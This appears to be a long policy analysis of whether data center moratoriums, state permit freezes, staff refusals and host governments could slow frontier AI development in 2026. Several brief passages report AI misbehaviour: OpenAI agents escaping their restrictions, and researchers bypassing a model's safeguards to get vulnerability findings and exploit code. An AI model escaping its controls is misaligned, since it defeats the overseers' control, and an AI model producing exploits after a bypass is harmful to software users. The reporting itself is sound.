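SemiAnalysis has checked the moratoriums project by project. In September it found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in areas with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 GW of it faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By October, planned capacity in those areas was 21 GW, of which 2.3 GW faced delay. The delayed capacity belonged to three projects, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

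A moratorium can fail to stop a project for several reasons. It covers only the territory of the government that passed it. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause, which had no force in Hermantown. A pause on rezoning doesn't affect land that already has the right zoning. A one-year pause doesn't delay a project that needs its next approval in two years. And once a developer has its permits and has done substantial work, American courts usually let it finish under the old rules.

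That last protection covers most of the capacity due soon. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction, all due in 2027 and mostly more than half finished. Nearly 500 local governments is also a small share of the about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. A developer that meets a moratorium in one can try many others, although few of them have enough land and power.

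Data Center Watch's large numbers and SemiAnalysis's small ones are compatible, because they measure different things.

Data Center Watch adds up the estimated dollar value of projects, which is a poor guide to their capacity. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 3 GW. If the estimates leave out the chips, as announced budgets often do, the same sum might represent 10 GW. A few giant proposals can also change the total substantially. One project in Utah, backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, is priced at $100 billion, more than the combined value of the projects that opponents disrupted in the second quarter.

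It also counts blocked and delayed projects together, so a three-month wait for a hearing adds as much to the total as a cancellation. Cancellations seem to be much rarer. In February, Axios reported that Sightline Climate's database listed nine cancelled projects.

Many of the disrupted projects were only proposals, which SemiAnalysis had largely left out of its forecast anyway.

A project can also survive a refusal. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data center called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lay in the surrounding county, and switched to a design that needed far less water for cooling. A forecast of data center capacity would therefore treat Project Blue as delayed, even though it counts as a local defeat.

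SemiAnalysis's audit covers only areas with moratoriums. Opponents can also defeat a project elsewhere, by persuading a council to vote against rezoning or a developer to give up, so the 2.3 GW understates what they have achieved. The figure also leaves out the permit freeze in Texas, by far the largest restriction in force at the time.

Data Center Watch, like SemiAnalysis, sells its research. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and charges for its full reports ($2,500 for one of them), which are worth more to customers if the political risk looks serious. Data Center Watch is the better guide to how many people object, but SemiAnalysis is the better guide to how much will open. Although SemiAnalysis has a reputation to defend if projects run late, its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than five thousand sites.

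### Maine, New York and Texas

A state can close far more land to developers than a town can. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban on large data centers. The ban was temporary, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and the House failed to override the veto. The ban would hardly have affected the industry, since SemiAnalysis put the capacity involved at under 5 MW, according to 虎嗅网's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026).

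New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on permits for data centers above 50 MW (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). The legislature had already passed its own one-year pause, but Hochul's office said an executive order would be quicker. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the order applies only to projects without permits to begin construction and exempts hospitals, research centers and educational institutions. Hochul wanted time to assess the environmental effects and to finish rules on how data centers must supply their own power. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, said a moratorium would make New York less competitive with other states, which is the usual argument against one state refusing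 data centers on its own.

Texas matters much more, because it is the largest American market. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer rapid construction had angered many Texans, and Abbott was running for re-election. In June he told state agencies to make data centers pay for the grid equipment they needed. On 3 August he paused new grid connections until ERCOT, the grid operator, had audited the projects waiting to connect.

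*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Abbott widened the pause to environmental permits on 21 September. He wrote that until the audits were complete, the state's environmental regulator "will issue no permits sought by data center projects". This closed the main way around the first pause. A developer that could not connect to the grid might have built its own gas plant, as xAI did in Memphis, but a large gas plant needs an air permit.

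Regulators applied the moratorium less strictly than Abbott's letter ordered. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. On 18 November, Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that reviews had started again, two weeks after the election and three weeks before ERCOT planned to file its audit. The campaign may therefore have been at least as important a reason for the pause as the missing information.

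The freeze on environmental permits had lasted about eight weeks. Barkin and colleagues, writing before the election, thought some projects could withstand even a pause until December. They worried more about a proposal from Abbott's Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new rules. That could have extended the freeze to between eight months and a year.

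Their figures show that a few states could delay much more than hundreds of towns have. The Texas figure below is calculated from their statement that Texas accounts for close to 30% of the national total.

| Planned US capacity | GW |
|---|---|
| In areas with local moratoriums, October 2026 | 21 |
| Likely to be late because of those moratoriums | 2.3 |
| Expected to open in 2027 | 38 |
| Expected net additions in 2028 | 62 |
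| Share of the 2028 additions in Texas | about 18 |
| Share of the 2028 additions in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | about 30 |

Construction had not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, so it lacked the protection that partly built projects have. If every state in the last row had imposed a long pause, about 32 GW of the 2028 additions would have remained, along with all the data centers already running. Developers could have kept training models, and some of the lost capacity would have moved to other states or abroad. But growth would have slowed for the whole field, since several developers build in the same large states.

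Investors noticed the risk. On 5 November, two days after the election, an index of semiconductor shares fell 12.2%, its worst day since March 2020. *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026) links the fall to Democratic gains and cites an estimate by the bank UBS that about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause. Meta's president said that new data centers would be harder to build. The wider market was also falling, so the election was probably not the only cause of the fall in semiconductor shares.

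Other states have kept their restrictions. Oregon had already frozen the use of state land, and in October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, until July 2027.

### What the opponents want

Most Americans oppose local data centers. A Heatmap Pro poll from June 2026 found seven in ten opposed to data centers near their homes. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure.

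People who oppose data centers give mostly local reasons. They expect higher electricity bills, and several studies project that data centers will raise wholesale power prices by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. They worry about water use and do not always trust companies' promises to recycle water. They also dislike the noise, the loss of farmland and the gas turbines. Some developers have increased opposition by asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that Democrats are more likely to object to environmental damage, and Republicans to secrecy, falling property values and changes to the character of a place.

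Officials have given similar reasons for their pauses. Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources. Abbott asked developers about their electricity and water use, their owners and their tax breaks. As Hughes and Cobler describe the two governors' orders, neither was based on the danger of the models that a data center might train.

Dislike of AI itself probably makes the opposition larger. One petition against a proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, and the signers almost certainly don't all live nearby. Vila sees arguments "on both the right and the left against AI, against data centers". But people who dislike AI may be worried about lost jobs, fake videos or children's chatbots, and may never have heard the argument that a future model could escape its makers' control. The signatures don't show which of these concerns people had when they signed.

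The difference matters because developers can meet most local demands, such as paying for their own power lines and using less water, and still train the same models. Of the 20 candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues followed, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted only conditions, including studies of water use, payment for new infrastructure and more disclosure about projects. Both groups were split about evenly between the parties. Developers have already begun to offer credits toward household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop their non-disclosure agreements.

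Opponents who want to keep their land as it is are harder to satisfy, but they would be just as content if the data center went to the next county.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers across the country until Congress passed a set of protections. One of these would have the government review AI products for safety before their release, and others concern utility bills, jobs and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, which would make it harder for developers to continue abroad. Sanders has warned publicly that humans could lose control of AI, so the safety condition reflects a real concern.

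Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, a builder refused by one town could no longer go to the next, though existing data centers would keep running. Combining the causes is also risky for people who care mainly about safety. A promise of lower utility bills attracts far more supporters than a warning about runaway AI, but some of those supporters may lose interest once their utility bills fall.

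### Why a zoning board usually can't consider AI risk

Even if members of a town's zoning board fear that a company will train a dangerous model in a proposed data center, they will usually have to ignore that fear when they vote.

American towns have only the powers their states give them. Most states copied a model law from the 1920s that lets local governments regulate land to promote "health, safety, morals, or the general welfare". Courts read these words as covering the effects of a land use on the surrounding community, such as traffic, fumes, noise and fire. That reading leaves out dangers such as a model trained in Virginia helping someone make a weapon in another country, because the harm is unrelated to the land where the model was trained.

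A zoning board is especially constrained when it considers a special permit, because it then acts more like a court than a legislature. It has to apply the criteria in the local ordinance to the evidence it hears, and a judge can overturn a refusal based on anything else. Few ordinances, if any, list AI capabilities among those criteria. The board would also struggle to find out what a data center was for, because the same building can be used to train a frontier model or run ordinary business software, and a tenant can switch between the two without a new permit.

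A town council has more freedom when it votes on rezoning, because it is making law. Courts generally uphold a rezoning decision that is reasonably connected to the public welfare. A council member who fears AI can vote against the project and cite the water supply, as long as the concern about water is plausible.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for state restrictions on data centers. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so states may not block a plant on that ground. In 1976 California halted new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, arguing that without one the plants might become too expensive to run. The Supreme Court accepted this economic reason and upheld the halt in 1983, declining to investigate whether the legislators' true motive was safety. The halt stayed in place for decades. A state could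 likewise restrict data centers to protect its grid, even if many legislators were motivated by concerns about AI. But once the grid had enough power, the state would have to lift the restriction or find another reason for it.

Local pauses are also legally vulnerable if they last too long. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A town can extend a short pause, but each extension strengthens a developer's argument that the pause is really a ban.

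### How developers and governments override local refusals

Developers have started suing local governments. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Although the township had the formal power to refuse, it feared the cost of a long case and settled within weeks, allowing the project to go ahead. The site, which will draw more than a gigawatt, is part of Stargate, like Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

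Vila expects more fights over data centers to end up in court. A company that can pay for a gigawatt site can afford years of legal fees, while a rural township may have only a part-time lawyer. But the industry would find it hard to lobby or sue hundreds of local governments at once, and Aton points out that each new set of rules adds time and expense.

States can take the decision away from towns. In 2025 West Virginia exempted state-certified large data centers, and the power plants that serve them, from local zoning and noise rules. A state legislature that wants the investment can do this to any town, because towns get their zoning powers from the state. This is politically riskier where most voters oppose data centers, and West Virginia passed its law before the national backlash grew to its present size.

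The federal government has mostly worked around towns instead of overruling them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers and open federal land to them, since local zoning has much less force there. The Energy Department offered sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In December Trump asked for a law to override many state rules on AI, but apart from general permitting reforms, the request didn't cover data-center siting. He has little sympathy for the opponents, though. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, quotes him as saying that communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor".

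Congress could go further, as it did with mobile-phone masts. Since 1996, federal law has barred local governments from rejecting a mast because of the environmental effects of its radio waves if its emissions meet federal limits. They can still object to its height or position. A similar law for data centers would still let towns object to noise and water use, but would formally forbid them to reject a site because of the AI inside it.

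## Could researchers and engineers stop frontier AI by refusing to work?

An engineer who fears advanced AI can resign, and no court will order them back to work, whereas town officials who fear it usually have to give some other reason for refusing a data center. Many of the people who train frontier models fear what they are building, so they are more likely than a utility or a memory chip maker to refuse to cooperate for safety reasons.

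### Why developers find them hard to replace

Fairly few people know how to train a frontier model. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, credits about 280 people. AI companies have grown a great deal since then. A July 2026 count of LinkedIn profiles, reproduced by thezvi, found 10,473 staff at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic. But those totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and far fewer people could lead a large training run.

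Much of what frontier AI researchers and engineers know is not in any manual. A training run on many thousands of chips can go wrong in obscure ways, such as when a faulty chip returns slightly wrong numbers without crashing. Engineers learn to spot such problems mostly from experience. Even an expert from a rival company needs time to learn a new employer's code and equipment.

Pay reflects this scarcity. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A walkout would also leave expensive equipment without enough people to run it. A gigawatt data center costs its owner roughly $8 billion a year, or about $22 million a day, whether or not anyone is training a model there. The owner could use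 some of the chips to serve customers instead.

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the first systematic account of this leverage, surveys six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. Belfield attributes their successes to their being both an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs whom officials consult on a new and uncertain subject, and workers in short supply, whom employers needed to keep. He thought that further success would depend on both the shared culture and the shortage, and that neither was certain to last. The pay offers suggest that the shortage of top researchers lasted until at least 2025, but a shared culture is harder to maintain among tens of thousands of employees.

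The number of people who refuse matters less than which teams they work on. Suppose a training run needs ten specialised teams of eight, and each team can keep going with three people. The run continues if five people leave every team, fifty in all, but stalls if six leave a single team. Those six are a blocking set until the company transfers someone from another team, hires from a rival or automates their work.

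### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google employees learned in 2018 that their company was helping, about 4,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons.

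The staff had stopped Google's work on Maven, but the Pentagon turned to other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and the programme grew much larger. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

Other protests from those years failed. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with headsets, but the chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept it. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Maven is famous partly because the staff won, but that contract was small by Google's standards. Managers would fight much harder to keep frontier training going, because the future of their companies depends on it.

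### How OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision

The strongest evidence that AI staff can force a company to change course comes from the campaign to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit humanity rather than investors, and its power to dismiss the chief executive was the main check on how he ran the company.

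Three days later, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Soon more than 700 had signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The threat worked partly because the staff would have lost little by carrying it out, since they could have moved to Microsoft. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft, so part of the threat may have been a bluff.

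Employees who wanted to stop a dangerous project would have a harder time than OpenAI's staff, who would have gone on building frontier AI at Microsoft. No rival would hire them all if they refused to do the work, and a successful walkout would lower the value of their own shares. OpenAI's staff showed that a nearly unanimous workforce can overrule a board within a week, but that board's job was to restrain management.

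### The petitions of 2026

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They asked their own managers to keep to the same limits. The signers had seen the weakness of the Maven protest, which was that another company could take the work. But OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

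"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July, had far more senior backing. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August it had 1,324 signers, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reports.

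The signers did not threaten to withhold work. They set no deadline and asked nothing of their employers, which is probably why their employers could endorse the statement so readily. The signers wanted the option of a pause later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

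People who wanted stronger action disagreed about whether the mild wording was a mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement should have said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi preferred that version too, but expected that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. One of his readers argued instead that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and expected this one to have as little effect as physicists' letters against nuclear weapons.

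The same post by thezvi includes a count of signers by company, made by Andrew Trask on the day of publication.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Support was much higher among well-known researchers, who matter more to a training run than the average employee does. Even so, 3.3% is far below the 90% or more of OpenAI's staff who signed a threat to resign in 2023, and signing the 2026 statement was much easier than making that threat. A copy of the list made the same day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. If nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a statement that two of the main employers supported, presumably fewer would put their names to a strike.

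### Leaving in protest

Several employees went further and resigned. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that politicians won't restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is moving. He hopes to help change that at METR.

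Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in early September drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions".

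Two senior colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

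David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He explained why in an October essay for *The Atlantic*. OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, but Robinson argued that advanced AI needs the kind of care that the nuclear and aviation industries take. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training twice by then, both times after its own agents had escaped their restrictions.

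The companies probably lost little working time to these resignations, whose main effect was to inform people. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and his colleagues' replies made it hard to dismiss him as a lone pessimist. But investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock two months later.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then asked safety-minded employees to leave together. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admits that he once avoided thinking about the dangers because he loved the research, and he suspects others are doing the same. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes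 conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio also has an interest in persuading people to leave frontier developers, because he has jobs to fill at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That funding makes leaving easier for people who want to keep doing AI research, although it would pay for only a tiny part of the jobs and compute that frontier developers offer.

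### Why a walkout may never start

Most employees would lose a lot and achieve very little by refusing alone, so they have reason to wait for others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much can depend on the order in which people are willing to act. He gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

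Suppose each of 100 employees will walk out once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 walks out alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have left. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still walk out, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to go first. Only one person would leave, even though the group's opinions were almost identical to those of the group in which everyone did.

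Someone who sees one resignation therefore can't tell whether the other 99 are content or waiting for a second. The 2023 letter at OpenAI shows how quickly the number of signatories can grow once enough names are visible. Coxon's resignation had a much larger audience, but no such cascade followed, perhaps because most of his colleagues had high thresholds or good reasons not to leave at all.

A proposal from May 2026 tries to avoid this problem with a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough of their peers at every leading company had made the same promise. Signers could then take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, with the companies' names hidden. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed not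 to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade immune systems.

In Granovetter's altered group, such a pledge would be enough to get everyone to walk out. Each person is willing to leave if the other 99 do, but nobody is willing to go second. If all 100 sign a pledge that takes effect at 100 signatures, they all leave at once, and each has at least as much company as they wanted. A pledge can't make unwilling people willing, though, so if half the group would never leave on any terms, it will never reach 100 signatures.

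The condition that every company must reach the required number of signers creates a different difficulty. The proposal lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had an even chance of reaching that number, all seven would do so only 0.8% of the time. With just the first three, the chance would be 12.5%. The condition protects signers from stopping alone, but it also lets the least worried workforce block everyone else, so the asymmetry claim applies among employees too.

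A shared shock could improve those odds a good deal. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and people from several rival companies signed it. But leaving companies out to make the condition easier to meet would shorten the pause. One estimate from around the time of the proposal put Meta and xAI two to five months behind the leading American developers. If that gap still holds, a year-long halt at the leaders alone would let those two take the lead well before it ended. Thezvi noted that xAI was the one major American developer missing from the July petition.

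Chinese employees would face the greatest personal danger. They have fewer precedents for this kind of collective action, and the government might punish them with far worse than the loss of a job. A pledge that includes them is therefore unlikely to take effect, and one without them could at best delay frontier AI until Chinese developers catch up. That delay might still be worthwhile if safety researchers or diplomats could use the extra months.

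The pledge also has practical problems. The organisers would need to confirm that signers worked at these companies without exposing them to their employers. They would also have to allow withdrawals and remove signers who changed jobs. If the condition were met, nothing could force signers to keep their promise, and someone who had signed believing it would never be met might well back out.

### What holds people back

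Shares discourage employees from quitting before the shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. The sums are far larger for someone who has been at a company longer. An OpenAI employee who received $1.5 million of stock at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would have about $3.75 million at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, ignoring dilution.

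Once employees' shares have vested and they can sell them, the money makes it easier to refuse to work. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to refuse, as few strikers in history could. Anthropic's listing may therefore make its long-serving staff more independent, though employees who keep their shares will still lose money if a walkout lowers the share price.

Companies have also used shares to keep departing employees quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose even their vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the rule after journalists exposed it,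 and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Coxon and Robinson could speak more freely than people who left before that change.

Foreign employees who refuse to work may lose the right to stay in the country. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India, according to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the obvious sponsors are other AI companies.

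Even an American citizen takes a legal risk by refusing to work without resigning. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions. It much less clearly protects people who refuse to build a product because it might harm the public, so a developer might be able to fire them. But employees may be freer than their managers to coordinate across companies. Benton points out that companies that jointly agreed to restrain themselves would risk antitrust liability. Antitrust law largely exempts workers in a labour dispute, though a judge might not count a walkout over a dangerous model as a labour dispute.

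Many people also expect that someone worse would replace them. Benton says this troubles many safety researchers he knows, who feel they must either make way for less conscientious people or risk taking part in enormous harm. The fifty landowners face the same substitution problem, except that a landowner's neighbour sells equivalent land, while a careful engineer's replacement may build a model less carefully.

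Frontier AI companies also tend to employ people who accept the work, because those who think it is wrong rarely apply and those who come to think so are likely to leave. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 would refuse to start a training run they thought was dangerous. If 50 of the 100 resign in protest before then, and only one of their 50 replacements would refuse, the number who would refuse falls from 100 to 51. Each round of resignations may leave fewer people willing to join the next.

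### Whether worried employees should leave or stay

The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known case against a mass exodus in *Against SURA* (autumn 2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried employees should resign, and careful companies and countries should stop, whatever anyone else does. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander explains that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he doubts that a general pause will happen, and if it doesn't, he wants the companies that reach very powerful AI first to be full of people who care about making it safe.

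In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a general pause is uncertain and that the world should prepare for its failure, but he denies that everyone must therefore stay in their jobs. He argues that some people can resign and raise the alarm while others work from inside, and he thinks a reasonable amount of resigning probably helps even if there is never a pause. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

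Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic argument on Alexander's side. Precautions such as extra monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies stopped, the companies behind would catch up, and the closer competition would push everyone to take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post and used it to advertise for engineers, though Decker says his views are independent. The argument supports keeping a lead only if the leading companies use it to improve safety. Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for one of them, thought it wasn't taking enough care.

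Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to racing to build powerful AI first. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) compares Alexander's fallback plan with openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but in practice both plans have the people who consider themselves the good guys rushing to build powerful AI before anyone else can. Every developer can use the same justification, and Coxon heard it from his colleagues at Anthropic.

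A company could also stop its most dangerous work without losing its careful staff. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading developer stop frontier training and move people to alignment research and products, then resume if no other developer follows. Such a pause would let rivals catch up somewhat, but it wouldn't break up the safety teams that Alexander wants to preserve. An employee can do something similar by asking to move from capabilities to safety, and a whole team that asked together would be harder to punish than one person.

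Whether someone should quit probably depends on their job. An engineer who makes training runs faster contributes directly to the race, and the main reason for them to stay is what they might do later, such as refuse a particular run or report a hidden problem. A safety researcher has a better reason to stay, because their departure may make the next model more dangerous, though this reason is weaker if Bengio is right that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. People in either job can also deceive themselves about their reasons, because staying usually pays far better.

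Staying to resist from inside is much more useful if employees decide beforehand what would make them refuse to work. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that his colleagues had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who thinks this way can let warning after warning pass, because each new model is only a little more alarming than the last. If a group had agreed in advance to stop work after, say, a second escape by the company's own agents, its members would at least know when to stop, and each would know that the others were expecting it too.

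## Could the governments that host AI companies stop frontier AI?

A host government is the government of a place where a developer has its legal home, offices or data centers. It can order the developer to stop and suppliers to stop serving the developer, or order them all to continue, whereas engineers who refuse to work withdraw only their own labour.

### What a government can do that a supplier can't

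A government can block frontier AI development with a single order that forbids every supplier of a necessary input from providing it, even if no supplier could block development alone. It can also prevent a sole supplier from blocking development by making it illegal to refuse to supply the input.

The United States hosts most of the leading developers outside China. Its federal and state governments already hold several powers over them.

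| Power | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners, including a developer's own staff, receive a technology |
| Procurement | Federal agencies, above all the Pentagon | Stop buying from a developer and keep its products out of government work |
| Emergency production powers | The president, under the Defense Production Act | Make companies fill government orders first |
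| Corporate approvals | State attorneys general | Oppose a restructuring, or set terms for it, if the developer began as a charity |
| Lawsuits | Federal and state authorities | Ask a court for penalties or for an order to change a dangerous practice |

Legislators wrote these laws for other problems, so officials have to interpret them broadly to apply them to frontier AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department interpreted the export rules very broadly.

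### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

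The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

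Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. It also says the government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the suspension did very little to reduce the hacking ability available worldwide.

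As one of Anthropic's investors and cloud providers, Amazon could have pressured the company directly, at some risk to its own business. It didn't have to, because the government refused in its place once Amazon's findings reached Washington. Other suppliers that can't afford to turn a developer away could also pass what they know to the government.

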